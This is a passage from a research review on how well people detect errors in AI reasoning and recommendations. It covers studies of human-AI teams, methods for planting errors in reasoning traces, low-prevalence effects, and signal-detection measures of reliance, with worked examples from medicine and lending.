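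Ratings again gave a different picture. On the logic questions, 45% of participants found the AI useful when they saw only its answer and confidence. With written explanations that also argued for a second answer whenever the AI was unsure, 63% did, and yet accuracy did not improve significantly. *(The gap on the beer reviews was 57% against 70%.)*

The study has two features that a hospital lacks. The researchers removed ambiguous reviews, and they told participants after every question whether their answer was right, so people could learn when to doubt the AI. Bansal and colleagues also list a quiz-game study by Feng and Boyd-Graber among those in which the AI alone did best. Fok and Weld, who both worked on that paper, count the same quiz-game study as one of the five successes in their table.

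Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, looked at the question more broadly. They combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, and expressed each one as Hedges' g:

g = J × (team's average score − comparison's average score) / standard deviation of the scores,

where J is a correction slightly below 1 for small samples. A g of 0.5 means that the team scored half a standard deviation higher. Against people alone, the average was +0.64. Against whichever of the two was better alone, it was −0.23, and for tasks in which people chose from a fixed set of options it was −0.27.

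The result depended heavily on whether the human or the AI was better alone. Teams gained 0.46 over their better member when that was the human, and lost 0.54 when it was the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues discuss a set of experiments that shows both cases, with the same interface and an AI that was 73% accurate each time. On fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55% and the team scored 69%, which was worse than the AI alone. On bird photographs, people alone scored 81% and the team scored 90%, which was better than either alone. A likely reason is that people who are good at a task are also better at telling when to overrule the AI.

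An update by the same researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covers only generative AI and draws on 1,955 results from 420 papers. Its averages are similar to the earlier ones, at +0.53 compared with people alone and −0.35 compared with the better of people or AI alone. The second figure is much less certain than the first because only 54 of the 451 experiments measured the AI alone.

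Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis, but in the 2026 update they were associated with larger gains over people alone. The same result would appear if explanations merely persuaded people to follow an AI that performed better than they did. Online crowdworkers also benefited less than other participants in the update, whereas participant type had made no significant difference in 2024. Vaccaro and colleagues call these newer comparisons exploratory because studies with explanations may differ from the rest in other ways. AI agents also did the searching and data extraction for the update, and human checks covered only 30 papers at each stage.

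A study of AI reasoning needs to score people alone, the AI alone, people with the AI's answer, and people with both the answer and the reasoning. Scoring the AI takes almost no extra work, since the researcher only has to mark answers that participants see anyway. Comparing the last two scores isolates the effect of the reasoning. Comparing people who have the AI's help with the better of people alone and the AI alone shows whether combining them was worthwhile.

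In high-stakes work, a team of a person and an AI may be the right choice even if it is less accurate than the AI alone. The law may require a human decision, and some errors are far worse than others. Suppose an AI gives wrong advice in 5 of 100 cases. A doctor corrects three of those errors but also overrules four correct recommendations, so the team gets 94 cases right and the AI alone gets 95. If the three corrected errors would have put fluid into patients' lungs and the four new ones only delayed treatment by an hour, the team did better. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore recommend measures that weight errors by how serious they are.

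### What participants know that the AI does not

A doctor can add to an AI's advice with information the AI lacks. Suppose the doctor in the kidney case has seen that the patient's legs are swollen and that he gets breathless when he lies flat, but nobody has entered this in the record given to the model. Both signs suggest too much fluid, so they count against step 3. The AI's reasoning might prompt the doctor to use this knowledge or distract the doctor from it.

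Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, ran an experiment with 752 online participants who played hiring managers. Each job candidate had scores from 1 to 5 for education, experience and "personality fit". A formula determined who was worth hiring, with a weight of 1 for education, 1.2 for experience and 1.5 for personality fit. Participants learned the pattern from ten past decisions. They then judged 20 candidates on education and experience alone, and another 20 on all three scores. The AI, a version of Google's Gemini, never had the personality scores, and the researchers told participants this before they judged the second 20.

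For every candidate, participants first decided alone, then saw the AI's recommendation and decided again. A third of the participants saw no reasoning, a third saw one paragraph, and a third saw three. The researchers chose the formula's weights so that the AI would be more accurate than people who lacked the personality scores and less accurate than people who had them. Participants did not learn during the task whether their decisions were right.

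| | No reasoning | One paragraph | Three paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI, without personality scores | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreed with the AI, with personality scores | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Accuracy gained from personality scores | 18.2% | 16.2% | 15.0% |

People who saw reasoning agreed with the AI more often, even though they knew that it lacked the most important fact. They also gained less accuracy from that fact, which only they knew, by 2 to 3.2 points out of a possible 18.2, or perhaps a ninth to a sixth of its value. "Crowds out" is a strong phrase for an effect of this size, although losing three correct decisions in every hundred would matter in a hospital.

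Even this estimate may be somewhat too high. The gain is the change in accuracy from the first half of the experiment to the second, and showing reasoning had also raised accuracy slightly in the first half, when following the AI was a good policy. The gain may therefore be smaller partly because accuracy started higher. The increase in agreement with the AI, about four points in the second half, doesn't depend on that starting point, but agreeing is not a mistake when the AI is right.

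Participants also did not read a raw reasoning trace. For the three-paragraph version, the researchers had a model turn Gemini's reasoning into three reasons for the decision, written in the first person as if it were still working the problem out. The result is closer to a post-hoc explanation. A real trace might have shown more doubt, and readers might have trusted it less.

The design is worth copying for other kinds of decision. A researcher could give half of the doctors the observation about the swollen legs, tell them that the AI lacks it, and vary whether they see the four steps. Because participants commit to an answer before the AI's advice appears, the researcher can also see who first chose the right treatment and then changed it. Chen and colleagues point out that experts might be less swayed than their participants, because they have more confidence in their own knowledge, or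 more swayed, because they may find arguments in their own jargon more convincing.

### What participants gain or lose

Researchers usually put something at stake by paying for correct answers. On the review tasks, Bansal and colleagues paid 5 cents for each one, plus a bonus of 50 cents for accuracy above 90% or a dollar for accuracy above 95%. Someone who copied the AI on all 50 reviews would get 42 right and earn $2.10, with no bonus. Someone who got 48 right would earn $3.40, so participants had a financial reason to try to improve on the AI's answers.

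Chen and colleagues paid participants a base of $4 plus 7.5 cents for each correct decision, up to a total of $10. This gives people an incentive to try, but a very weak one to resist the AI's reasoning. A 3.2 percentage point loss in accuracy over 20 final decisions amounts to less than one correct decision, or about 5 cents.

These schemes also treat all mistakes alike. Let L be the cost of accepting a wrong answer, F the cost of rejecting a right one, and p the probability that the AI is wrong. On a question with two options, a participant who wants to minimise the expected cost should reject the answer when

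p × L > (1 − p) × F, or equivalently p > F / (F + L).

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, so it is best to accept any answer that is more likely right than wrong. If giving fluid wrongly is nine times as bad as withholding it wrongly, the doctor should withhold it once the chance of error exceeds 10%. Participants in a study that penalises both errors equally can therefore seem too trusting for a hospital when they are only responding to the payments. Researchers can come closer to the real decision by deducting more for accepting a wrong answer than for rejecting a right one, and they should report the full payment scheme so that readers can work out the threshold.

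Small payments are good enough for comparing displays under the same conditions, for example to learn whether people catch more errors with a summary than with a trace. But the results can't be used to estimate how often a doctor would catch the same errors when a patient could die. None of these experiments varied the amount at stake, so we can't tell from them how the results would change if the stakes were higher. Higher stakes may not make people careful enough either, since Buçinca and colleagues cite research in which people took mental shortcuts even in medical diagnosis.

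School mathematics has different strengths. Fok and Weld borrow a distinction from research on groups between *intellective* tasks, which have an answer that one person can prove to another, and *judgmental* tasks, which don't. A mathematics problem is intellective because everyone accepts the same rules, the problem contains all the information needed, and a student who couldn't have found the solution may still recognise it as correct. The researcher also knows exactly which step is wrong. If people can't find a false step in a mathematics problem, they probably won't find one in a messier case. But success in mathematics is only weak evidence of how well they would do when the facts are incomplete and experts disagree.

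The kidney case raises both kinds of question. Step 3 is false, and anyone with the right training can explain why, as they could for a wrong line of algebra. How much fluid a particular patient can tolerate is a matter of judgment, and two good cardiologists may disagree. Researchers can use mathematics problems to develop a way of showing reasoning that makes steps like the third easier to check, but they need trials with practitioners to find out whether it improves treatment.

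## Preparing the reasoning and planting errors in it

Researchers plant errors because a model's own mistakes are hard to test with. A real mistake may spread over several steps, and experts may disagree about where it starts. It may also appear in a trace but not in its summary, which makes the two hard to compare. Lim and colleagues wanted to compare six formats, so they planted the errors themselves.

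### From a correct argument to a flawed one

They first had GPT-5, an OpenAI model, solve arithmetic, factual and logic problems in all six formats. They kept only the 27 of 140 problems that the model got right every time. Without this filter, one format might have seemed easier to check just because its answers were more often right. But the remaining problems are probably easy, and people may find errors in easy problems more readily.

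Everything except the feature under test should then stay the same. If a study compares two layouts, both need to contain the same false step and the information a reader needs to recognise it as false. They should also be about equally long, since having more text to search may itself cause people to miss more.

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes the next stage in unusual detail. The researchers used 400 moral scenarios, each a picture with a short text, and had an AI judge whether the behaviour was acceptable. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can read images, wrote the reasoning. They told it to mention only what it could see or read, and not to skip or contradict any step. A second model screened the results, two people checked them, and the researchers replaced any that failed.

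To plant an error, they had a model score how much the verdict depended on each sentence. They then altered one important sentence in one of three ways:

- **Omission:** delete the sentence and smooth over the gap.
- **Contradiction:** rewrite the sentence so that it conflicts with something else in the argument.
- **Hallucination:** add a plausible detail that neither the picture nor the text supports.

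Choosing an important sentence matters because overlooking an irrelevant mistake does no harm. A model then checked that the edit had introduced the intended error and no other type of error. If the check failed, the researchers tried a different edit.

Finally, two people reviewed a sample of 120 altered arguments. They found the intended error in 95.8% and an unintended second error in 3.3%. Second errors are a problem because a participant who flags one gets credit for finding the planted error without having seen it.

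Researchers usually report how well such judges agree as Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

On the clean arguments, Park and colleagues' two judges agreed 96.6% of the time, with a kappa of .87. These figures imply that they would have agreed about 74% of the time by chance. Nearly all the arguments were clean, so two people who ticked "clean" out of habit would often have agreed. A kappa of .87 is still high, but these judges were members of the research team. Outside judges who don't know which version they are reading would be better.

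Park and colleagues also scored the arguments with ROSCOE, a set of programs that rate written reasoning, and the result was less clear-cut. Omissions strongly affected the score for missing steps and left the score for self-consistency almost unchanged, as they should. Contradictions lowered both scores, and affected the missing-step score slightly more (1.24 standard deviations against 1.04). Park and colleagues say that each kind of edit leaves the other score essentially unchanged, but this is true only of omissions. Reversing an important step also removes the support it gave, so the two types of error may be hard to separate completely.

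A study also needs the clean arguments as controls so that researchers can count false alarms. Each participant should see only one version of an argument, clean or altered, because anyone who saw both could find the error by comparing them.

### One argument, four versions

Suppose that a bank has two rules. A borrower's debt payments can't exceed 40% of take-home pay, and the borrower's income must be secure for the whole term of the loan. An applicant takes home £3,000 a month, pays £600 on other debts, and wants a three-year loan that would cost £450 a month. Her job contract ends in five months, but her file contains a signed renewal for another four years. An AI recommends approval and gives a loan officer this argument:

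1. With the new loan, she would pay £600 + £450 = £1,050 a month on debts, which is 35% of her take-home pay.
2. This is within the bank's limit of 40%.
3. Her contract ends in five months, but she has signed a four-year renewal, so her income will last for the three years of the loan.
4. She meets both of the bank's rules, so the bank should approve the loan.

The argument is sound. Each flawed version changes only step 3:

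| Planted error | New step 3 | How the officer could find it |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The loan would run for three years, with the same repayment due on the first day of each month and no fee for early repayment. | Ask what shows that her income will last |
| Contradiction | Her contract ends in five months, but she has signed a four-year renewal, so her income will not last for the three years of the loan. | Compare the step with step 4 |
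| Hallucination | Her contract ends in five months, but her employer has promised a permanent post, so her income will last for the three years of the loan. | Look for the promise in the file |

All four versions of the step have 25 or 26 words. In the version with the omission, a harmless sentence about the loan's terms replaces the missing text, so the officer can't spot the flaw from the argument's length. The statements in this version are all true, but they don't support the claim that she meets the second rule.

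The recommendation is right in every version, so the researcher can see whether people judge the reasoning separately from the answer. The researcher can make the recommendation wrong by taking the renewal out of the file. The omission and the hallucination then both support a loan that the bank should refuse. But no version can have sound reasoning and a wrong recommendation, because a correct argument from the facts in the file can't lead to a recommendation that breaks the bank's rules.

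### Which errors people noticed

Park and colleagues recruited 800 workers in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each worker saw only one argument, so no earlier argument could affect the answer. The argument had either no error or one of the three errors. The researchers also changed a few words to make its tone hedged ("might", "perhaps"), neutral ("likely", "suggests") or confident ("definitely", "clearly"). Each scenario appeared with two verdicts, one that matched the answer key and one that didn't.

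Participants said whether the reasoning contained "a factual or logical error". They then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgments.

| Reasoning | Flagged an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Hallucination | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

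People noticed contradictions and hallucinations much more often than omissions. Even with no planted error, 15.5% flagged the reasoning. An omission raised that rate by about 24 percentage points, and a contradiction raised it by more than 53.

Whether the verdict matched the answer key also had a large effect. When it did, 4% of people flagged clean reasoning and 31% flagged omissions. When it didn't, the figures rose to 27% and 48%. Park and colleagues suggest that some people treated a verdict they disagreed with as a sign of bad reasoning. But some of the 27% may have been right, since an argument for a wrong verdict is probably flawed, even if the flaw fits none of the three error types. The 4% is therefore a better estimate of false alarms on sound reasoning.

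The wording of the question may have made omissions look harder to notice than they are. In the loan example, an officer who saw that step 3 proved nothing about income might still answer "no", because the step contains no false fact and no invalid inference. When Park and colleagues gave an AI judge the same general question, it caught 31% of omissions. When they gave it definitions of the three error types, it caught 79%, and its false-alarm rate stayed at 20%. People might improve less, but a study that plants omissions should tell participants that a missing step counts as an error. Lim and colleagues included "missing reasoning step" as an option when they asked what kind of error a trace contained, but it was always a wrong answer because they planted no omissions.

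People flagged fewer arguments when the wording was confident (40.5%) than when it was neutral (47.0%) or hedged (50.4%), while agreement and trust hardly changed. Park and colleagues conclude that a confident tone makes people scrutinize arguments less. They describe these rates as averages over the three error types, but that average would be about 58%, so the figures must also include arguments without errors. The lower rate for confident arguments could therefore mean that people caught fewer errors, raised fewer false alarms, or both. The effect was largest for omissions, which suggests that people did miss more errors, but some of it could be a general reluctance to object to confident text.

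### Whether people trusted what they failed to check

People who flagged an error tended to agree with the verdict less (a correlation of −.29) and to trust the system less (−.45). Park and colleagues take these correlations as a sign that people's trust reflects agreement with the verdict rather than the quality of the reasoning. But a negative correlation does not show that anything went wrong, because a perfect reader would produce one too, by flagging and distrusting every flawed argument and trusting every sound one. Someone who flagged and trusted at random would produce a correlation near zero.

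People's ratings after they missed an error are a better test. Those who missed the error in a flawed argument gave an average trust rating of 3.12, close to the 3.23 for clean reasoning, while those who flagged it gave 1.99. Park and colleagues also counted how often a missed error coincided with high reliance, defined as a rating of at least 5 for either agreement or trust. This happened in 27.5% of all omission trials, 14.5% of contradiction trials and 13.0% of hallucination trials.

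These shares make omissions look especially prone to misplaced trust, but people also missed many more of them. Dividing by the share of errors missed gives a fairer comparison:

| | Errors missed | Missed with high reliance | High reliance among those who missed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 60.6% | 27.5% | 45% |
| Contradiction | 31.0% | 14.5% | 47% |
| Hallucination | 33.7% | 13.0% | 39% |

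People who missed an omission were therefore about as likely to rely on the system as people who missed a contradiction. Omissions were more dangerous in this experiment because people noticed them less often.

Even these shares probably overstate misplaced trust, because a person could count as highly reliant just by agreeing with a correct verdict, and the average trust of those who missed an error was below the midpoint of the scale. The paper's figures are also inconsistent. An appendix splits the same measure by verdict and gives 42% and 35% for omissions, which cannot average to 27.5%. Omissions are well ahead as a share of all trials in both sets of figures, but the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

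### Planted errors and real ones

A planted error is more isolated than most real ones. It changes a single step, while the rest of the argument was written to follow from the correct version. A model that makes its own mistake in step 1 will often build steps 2 and 3 on it, so the steps don't visibly contradict each other. A researcher who plants a wrong number must therefore decide whether to carry it through the later steps. If those steps keep the original figure, people can find the error by comparing numbers.

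The mix of errors also matters. Park and colleagues had six image-reading models reason about 200 scenarios and used GPT-5.2 to label the errors. Omissions were the most common type for every model, at roughly 56% to 68%. The paper describes these percentages as shares of the arguments, but at least for GPT-5.2 the figure must be a share of the errors, because the same labels show errors in only 23% of that model's arguments.

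Even the 23% is doubtful. With the instructions used for labelling, the judge wrongly flagged 20% of the clean arguments and caught 79% to 99% of the planted errors. If it was equally accurate on GPT-5.2's own arguments, only about 4% or 5% of them contained an error. The two AI judges that Park and colleagues compared disagreed mostly about subtle omissions, so false flags may have inflated that category in particular.

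A medical study gives some independent support. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), doctors checked 356 notes that an AI had drafted from recordings of their own appointments. Of these, 18% left out something the doctor would have included, 11.5% contained something invented, and 9.3% misreported or wrongly included something said at the visit. But the doctors rated nine inventions and seven omissions as potentially serious, so the most common type of error was not clearly the worst.

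Omissions make up an even larger share of errors in medical advice. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) tested 20 language models and four clinical AI tools on cases that doctors had sent to specialists. Over 80% of the severe errors were failures to recommend something the patient needed. *IatroBench* (2026) reports more harm from omissions than from harmful advice in all six models tested, although one of those models did the scoring. These studies cover missing facts or treatments rather than missing premises, and an argument can skip a premise but still recommend the right treatment. Even so, omissions are common enough to include in a study of high-stakes advice.

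Omissions are also hard for a reader to spot. *For the record*, a review of tools that draft clinical notes from speech, attributes this to the reader having to notice that something is absent. The doctors in Taylor and colleagues' study had been at the appointment and could draw on their memory of it. A doctor reading an AI's reasoning about a colleague's patient may have no such memory to compare it with.

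A study that plants only arithmetic slips may therefore overstate how well people check reasoning. If step 1 of the loan argument gave the total as £1,150, the officer could find the mistake with a calculator, without opening the file or knowing the bank's rules. A high detection rate for such slips wouldn't show that officers notice a missing step about income. Lim and colleagues planted false premises as well as wrong calculations, which is better, but their results can't show how well any format helps people find omissions. A researcher should include several types of error and report the detection rate for each, since an overall average depends on how many of each type were planted.

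### Choosing how many arguments contain an error

The right base rate depends on what the study is for. Planting errors in about half the arguments makes sense for comparing two displays, because each participant then supplies as much evidence about catching errors as about false alarms. At a realistic rate of 5%, a participant who judged 20 arguments would see only one error on average.

Drawing each participant's items at random is better than giving everyone exactly ten flawed arguments out of twenty. With a fixed split, people who suspect it is even may count their answers and flag or accept the last few items to reach ten of each. Park and colleagues avoided this problem by showing each person only one argument, so nobody can tell from their data whether a particular person was careful or just inclined to object.

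What researchers tell participants about errors also matters. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that 93% of people who were warned later reported noticing errors, compared with 81.6% of those who weren't. These are self-reports, so they don't prove that the warning helped anyone find more errors. But asking "does this contain an error?" after every item is itself a warning, and a doctor on a ward gets no such reminder. To estimate how often doctors would catch errors unprompted, a study can ask only what treatment they would give on each item, and save questions about the reasoning until the end.

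### When errors are rare

If half the test items contain errors, the measured detection rate will probably overstate how often people would catch errors from a system that is seldom wrong. Psychologists have long known that people miss more targets when targets are rare, whether they are looking for weapons in luggage or cancers in scans.

Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which students judged whether pictures of white blood cells showed cancerous cells. Before each block of pictures, the researchers told the students what share was cancerous, but gave them no feedback during the main task. When the share was 10%, students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells. When cancerous cells were more common, students missed a smaller percentage of them but raised more false alarms.

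Taking a majority vote made things slightly worse. If each person independently spots a rare cell with probability p, at least two out of three will spot it with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p),

which is lower than p whenever p is below one half. With p at .489, the vote succeeds 48.4% of the time. A hospital that asks three doctors to check the AI and follows the majority would gain nothing if each doctor missed more than half the errors. A rule under which a single objection triggers a review would catch more, but would also produce more false alarms.

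People miss more targets when targets are rare, and the main cause seems to be a change in response bias (c), not in discrimination (d′). *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. When targets were rare, people became much more inclined to answer that there was no target, with a shift of 1.80 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from other items showed no significant change. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so publication bias may have exaggerated the figure. If the same holds for AI reasoning, a researcher can plant errors in half the items to compare how well people spot them with two different displays, but can't assume that people would catch the same share of errors in a hospital where errors are rare.

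Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in studies that gave people feedback on whether each answer was right, probably because the feedback taught them how rare targets were. In some experiments without feedback, people became more willing to call something a target as targets grew rare. Epping and colleagues' students had no feedback, but the researchers had told them the rate. So a doctor who rarely learns how a case turned out may react less strongly to rare errors than those students did, though a doctor who has heard that the model is 99% accurate might react as strongly.

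Models that err less often could therefore make people worse at catching the errors that remain. Suppose that a model gives wrong advice in 100 of 1,000 cases and doctors miss 30 of the errors. A better model is wrong in only 10 cases, but doctors who have come to expect good advice miss 5 of them. Fewer patients receive the wrong treatment, but the doctors now catch only half of the model's errors instead of 70%, so the hospital can't rely on their review as much as before. The experiments used images, so studies of AI reasoning need to test the effect directly, for example by giving one group errors in half the items and another group errors in a tenth.

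Planted errors may also help people stay alert in ordinary work. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls when only 10% of the displays contained one. In one of two rounds, the researchers added 50 displays and gave feedback after each, circling the T if there was one. About half of the students got these displays scattered among the ordinary ones, and all 50 contained a T. The other students got them in a single block, and only half of the displays contained a T. Both methods helped the students find more of the rare Ts in the ordinary displays, with almost no increase in false alarms. Airport security uses a similar method, projecting fictitious weapons into X-ray images of real bags.

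The extra targets helped more when they closely matched the real ones. When students searched for both T and O, practice finding one letter did little to help them find the other. So a bank that wants its loan officers to keep noticing missing steps would have to plant missing steps, since planting wrong sums might only make the officers better at finding those.

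## Scoring how well people tell right answers from wrong ones

The simplest way to score participants is to count how often they correctly judge whether the AI's answer is right. In an invented example, three doctors each review 200 treatment recommendations from an AI, 100 of which are wrong.

| Doctor | Wrong recommendations flagged | Right recommendations flagged | Judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
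| Ali | 40 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 65% |
| Brandt | 90 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 65% |
| Cole | 65 of 100 | 35 of 100 | 65% |

The scores are equal, but Ali misses 60 wrong recommendations and Brandt misses 10. The tie also depends on how many of the recommendations are wrong. If 5% were wrong and each doctor still flagged the same share of right and wrong recommendations, Ali would be correct 87.5% of the time, Cole 65% and Brandt 42.5%.

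Average trust doesn't show whether people can tell right answers from wrong ones either. If half the recommendations are wrong, a doctor who gives the right ones a trust rating of 7 and the wrong ones a 1 averages 4, the same as a doctor who gives everything a 4. Self-reported reliance mostly tracks agreement with the AI. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported relying more on the AI followed its recommendations more often (a correlation of .425). People who made more use of the underlying evidence tended to report relying on the AI less, so a low rating can come from someone who is checking carefully.

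### From four counts to two measures

A better score keeps right and wrong answers apart. Each judgment has one of four outcomes:

| | Participant flags the answer | Participant accepts the answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI's answer is wrong | Hit | Miss |
| AI's answer is right | False alarm | Correct acceptance |

Two rates summarise the table:

H = hits / number of wrong answers

F = false alarms / number of right answers

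Ali's hit rate H is .40 and his false-alarm rate F is .10, and neither means much without the other. His rate of overreliance is 1 − H, or .60.

Signal detection theory combines them. It assumes that every answer strikes the person as more or less suspicious. Wrong answers seem more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap, and some right answers look worse than some wrong ones. The person flags any answer that passes a certain threshold of suspicion. Discrimination, d′, is the distance between the averages of the two groups, in standard deviations, as *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) defines it. Response bias, c, is the position of the threshold:

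d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on a bell curve. z(.50) is 0, z(.84) is about 1 and z(.16) is about −1. For Ali, z(.40) is −0.25 and z(.10) is −1.28, so his d′ is 1.03 and his c is 0.77. A positive c means that he tends to accept answers. Brandt's d′ is also 1.03 but her c is −0.77, so she can tell wrong from right as well as Ali but objects more readily. Cole has no bias, and his d′ is only 0.77. He matches their 65% because their lopsided thresholds make them misjudge more answers when half the answers are wrong. With a neutral threshold, Ali and Brandt would each have scored about 70%.

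A d′ of 0 means a person is guessing. When half the answers are wrong, an unbiased person with a d′ of 1 judges 69% of answers correctly, and one with a d′ of 2 judges 84% correctly.

The right remedy depends on which of the two numbers is the problem. If Ali misses too many errors, the hospital could tell him how often the AI is wrong, and he might lower his threshold. That wouldn't help Cole, who needs to see something that makes wrong recommendations look different from right ones. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applied signal detection to people who oversee AI in high-risk settings. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists what can stop such people from noticing a relevant cue, including badly designed interfaces, too little time and a lack of training or motivation. A low d′ doesn't show which of these is the cause.

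Scores for individual participants need a correction when each person judges only a few answers. Someone who flags all four wrong answers has an H of 1, and z(1) is infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which measured how well people could tell AI teammates from human ones, used a common fix:

corrected H = (hits + 0.5) / (number of wrong answers + 1)

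and the same for F. With four wrong and four right answers, a perfect participant then gets a d′ of 2.56. With twenty of each, a perfect participant gets 3.96. So researchers should compare corrected scores only between people who judged the same number of answers.

### When participants answer first

Accepting a right answer may have nothing to do with the AI. If the doctor in the kidney case had already decided to withhold fluid and the AI recommended withholding it, the doctor's agreement says nothing about reliance. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore have participants answer, see the AI's advice, and answer again. They count only the cases in which the person and the AI first disagreed and one of them was right:

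relative AI reliance = switches to the AI's right answer / cases in which the person was wrong and the AI was right

relative self-reliance = right answers kept / cases in which the person was right and the AI was wrong

Both measures run from 0 to 1. The second would rise if a doctor first chose to withhold fluid, read the AI's four steps and still withheld it.

Schemmer and colleagues tried the measures on 200 online participants, who each judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI was right on half of the selected reviews. Half of the participants also saw highlighting on the words that had influenced the AI. The highlighting raised relative AI reliance from 29.6% to 38.9% (p = .05), while relative self-reliance went from 71.9% to 69.5%, a difference well within chance. Average trust on a seven-point scale was 4.45 without highlighting and 4.40 with it, so a trust questionnaire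 alone would have missed the change in AI reliance.

In the group without highlighting, people switched to right advice 29.6% of the time and to wrong advice 28.1% of the time, so they mostly kept their first answer whatever the AI advised. Schemmer and colleagues therefore seem too generous in taking the self-reliance of about 72% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. Treating the switches as acceptances gives a d′ of roughly 0.04 without highlighting, which is close to guessing, and 0.23 with it, so the highlighting may well have helped.

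The two measures should therefore be considered together. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), adding examples to explanations made people more likely to adopt right advice but also lowered relative self-reliance. An overall score for appropriate reliance can hide the same problem. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations raised such a score by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons, but people overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7%) than without them (40.0%). The paper cautions against taking the gain as evidence that people became better at telling right advice from wrong.

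*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, including skin cancer diagnosis and the detection of faked videos. When the AI contradicted a person, the person adopted its answer in 34% of the cases where the AI was right and kept their own correct answer in 80% of the cases where it was wrong. Berger and colleagues conclude that people are poor at telling right advice from wrong and also take too little advice.

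Which of these matters more varies with the task. On fake hotel reviews, where the AI was far more accurate than unaided people, people would have done much better just by accepting more advice. On book reviews, people were right 88% of the time, the AI 84%, and bias was already close to neutral. Only better discrimination could have helped much there. (Berger and colleagues define a hit as following right advice, the reverse of the definition above. This leaves d′ unchanged and flips the sign of c.)

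Measures of switching leave out the dangerous case where the person and the AI make the same mistake. If the doctor's first thought was also to give fluid, and the AI agrees, the patient gets the wrong treatment, but neither of Schemmer and colleagues' measures counts the error. H does, because the doctor accepted a wrong answer. People and AI systems tend to err on the same cases, so this is not rare. Measures of switching also require participants who know enough to give a meaningful first answer, so they wouldn't suit an experiment like Palod and colleagues', whose participants mostly couldn't solve the problems.

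### Five ways of showing an answer

Palod and colleagues put 25 people in each of five groups. Every participant saw eight problems in physics, chemistry and mathematics with an AI's answers, four right and four wrong. One group saw the answer alone. The others also saw one of these:

- the full reasoning trace
- a summary of the trace in under 250 words, by a separate model
- a post-hoc explanation of why the answer was correct
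- two post-hoc arguments, one for the answer and one against it

For each problem, participants said whether they could solve it. They then saw the AI's answer, judged whether it was correct, and rated their confidence in that judgment and their trust in the system. They earned $3 plus 25 cents for each correct judgment.

The paper gives the acceptance rates but not d′ or c, so this report calculates them from those rates in the last two columns below. H is 1 minus the acceptance rate for wrong answers, and F is 1 minus the acceptance rate for right ones. For the full traces, H is .46 and F is .25, so d′ = −0.10 − (−0.67) = 0.57.

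| Shown with the problem | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.1% | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 57.5% | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Explanation for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 0.54 | 0.19 |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.5% | 0.57 | 0.39 |

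(The paper's main tables give slightly different accuracies, such as 53.8% for the answer alone. The figures above come from its appendix and match the acceptance rates.)

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and explanations for the answer are "persuasive but not informative", and that only the arguments for and against improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Their numbers for traces don't fit this conclusion very well. Text that merely persuaded people would have raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. Starting from the answer-only group's d′ of 0.16, a shift in bias that raised acceptance of right answers to 75% would have raised acceptance of wrong answers to about 70%, but with traces it stayed at 54%.

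The traces raised discrimination in this sample at least as much as the arguments for and against did. But the gain came entirely from people accepting more right answers, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes that traces will help people spot false steps. The arguments for and against raised acceptance of right answers by less, but also lowered acceptance of wrong ones. In signal detection terms, the two displays produced almost the same discrimination with different biases toward accepting answers.

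Palod and colleagues' criticism applies better to the explanation for the answer. People accepted wrong answers more often with this display than with any other, and its d′ of 0.44 again came entirely from people accepting more right answers.

All of these differences are uncertain, because each group made only about 100 judgments of wrong answers. The 95% confidence interval for the rate of accepting a wrong answer is 44% to 63% with traces and 37% to 57% with arguments for and against. The gap in d′ between full traces and the answer alone is about 0.42, with a rough 95% interval of −0.1 to 0.9, which includes zero. That interval treats each person's judgments as independent, so it may be too narrow. Four of the eight problems, two with right answers and two with wrong ones, were also the same for everyone. Half of the judgments of wrong answers therefore concern just two problems, and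 an unusually obvious mistake in one trace could have changed the result.

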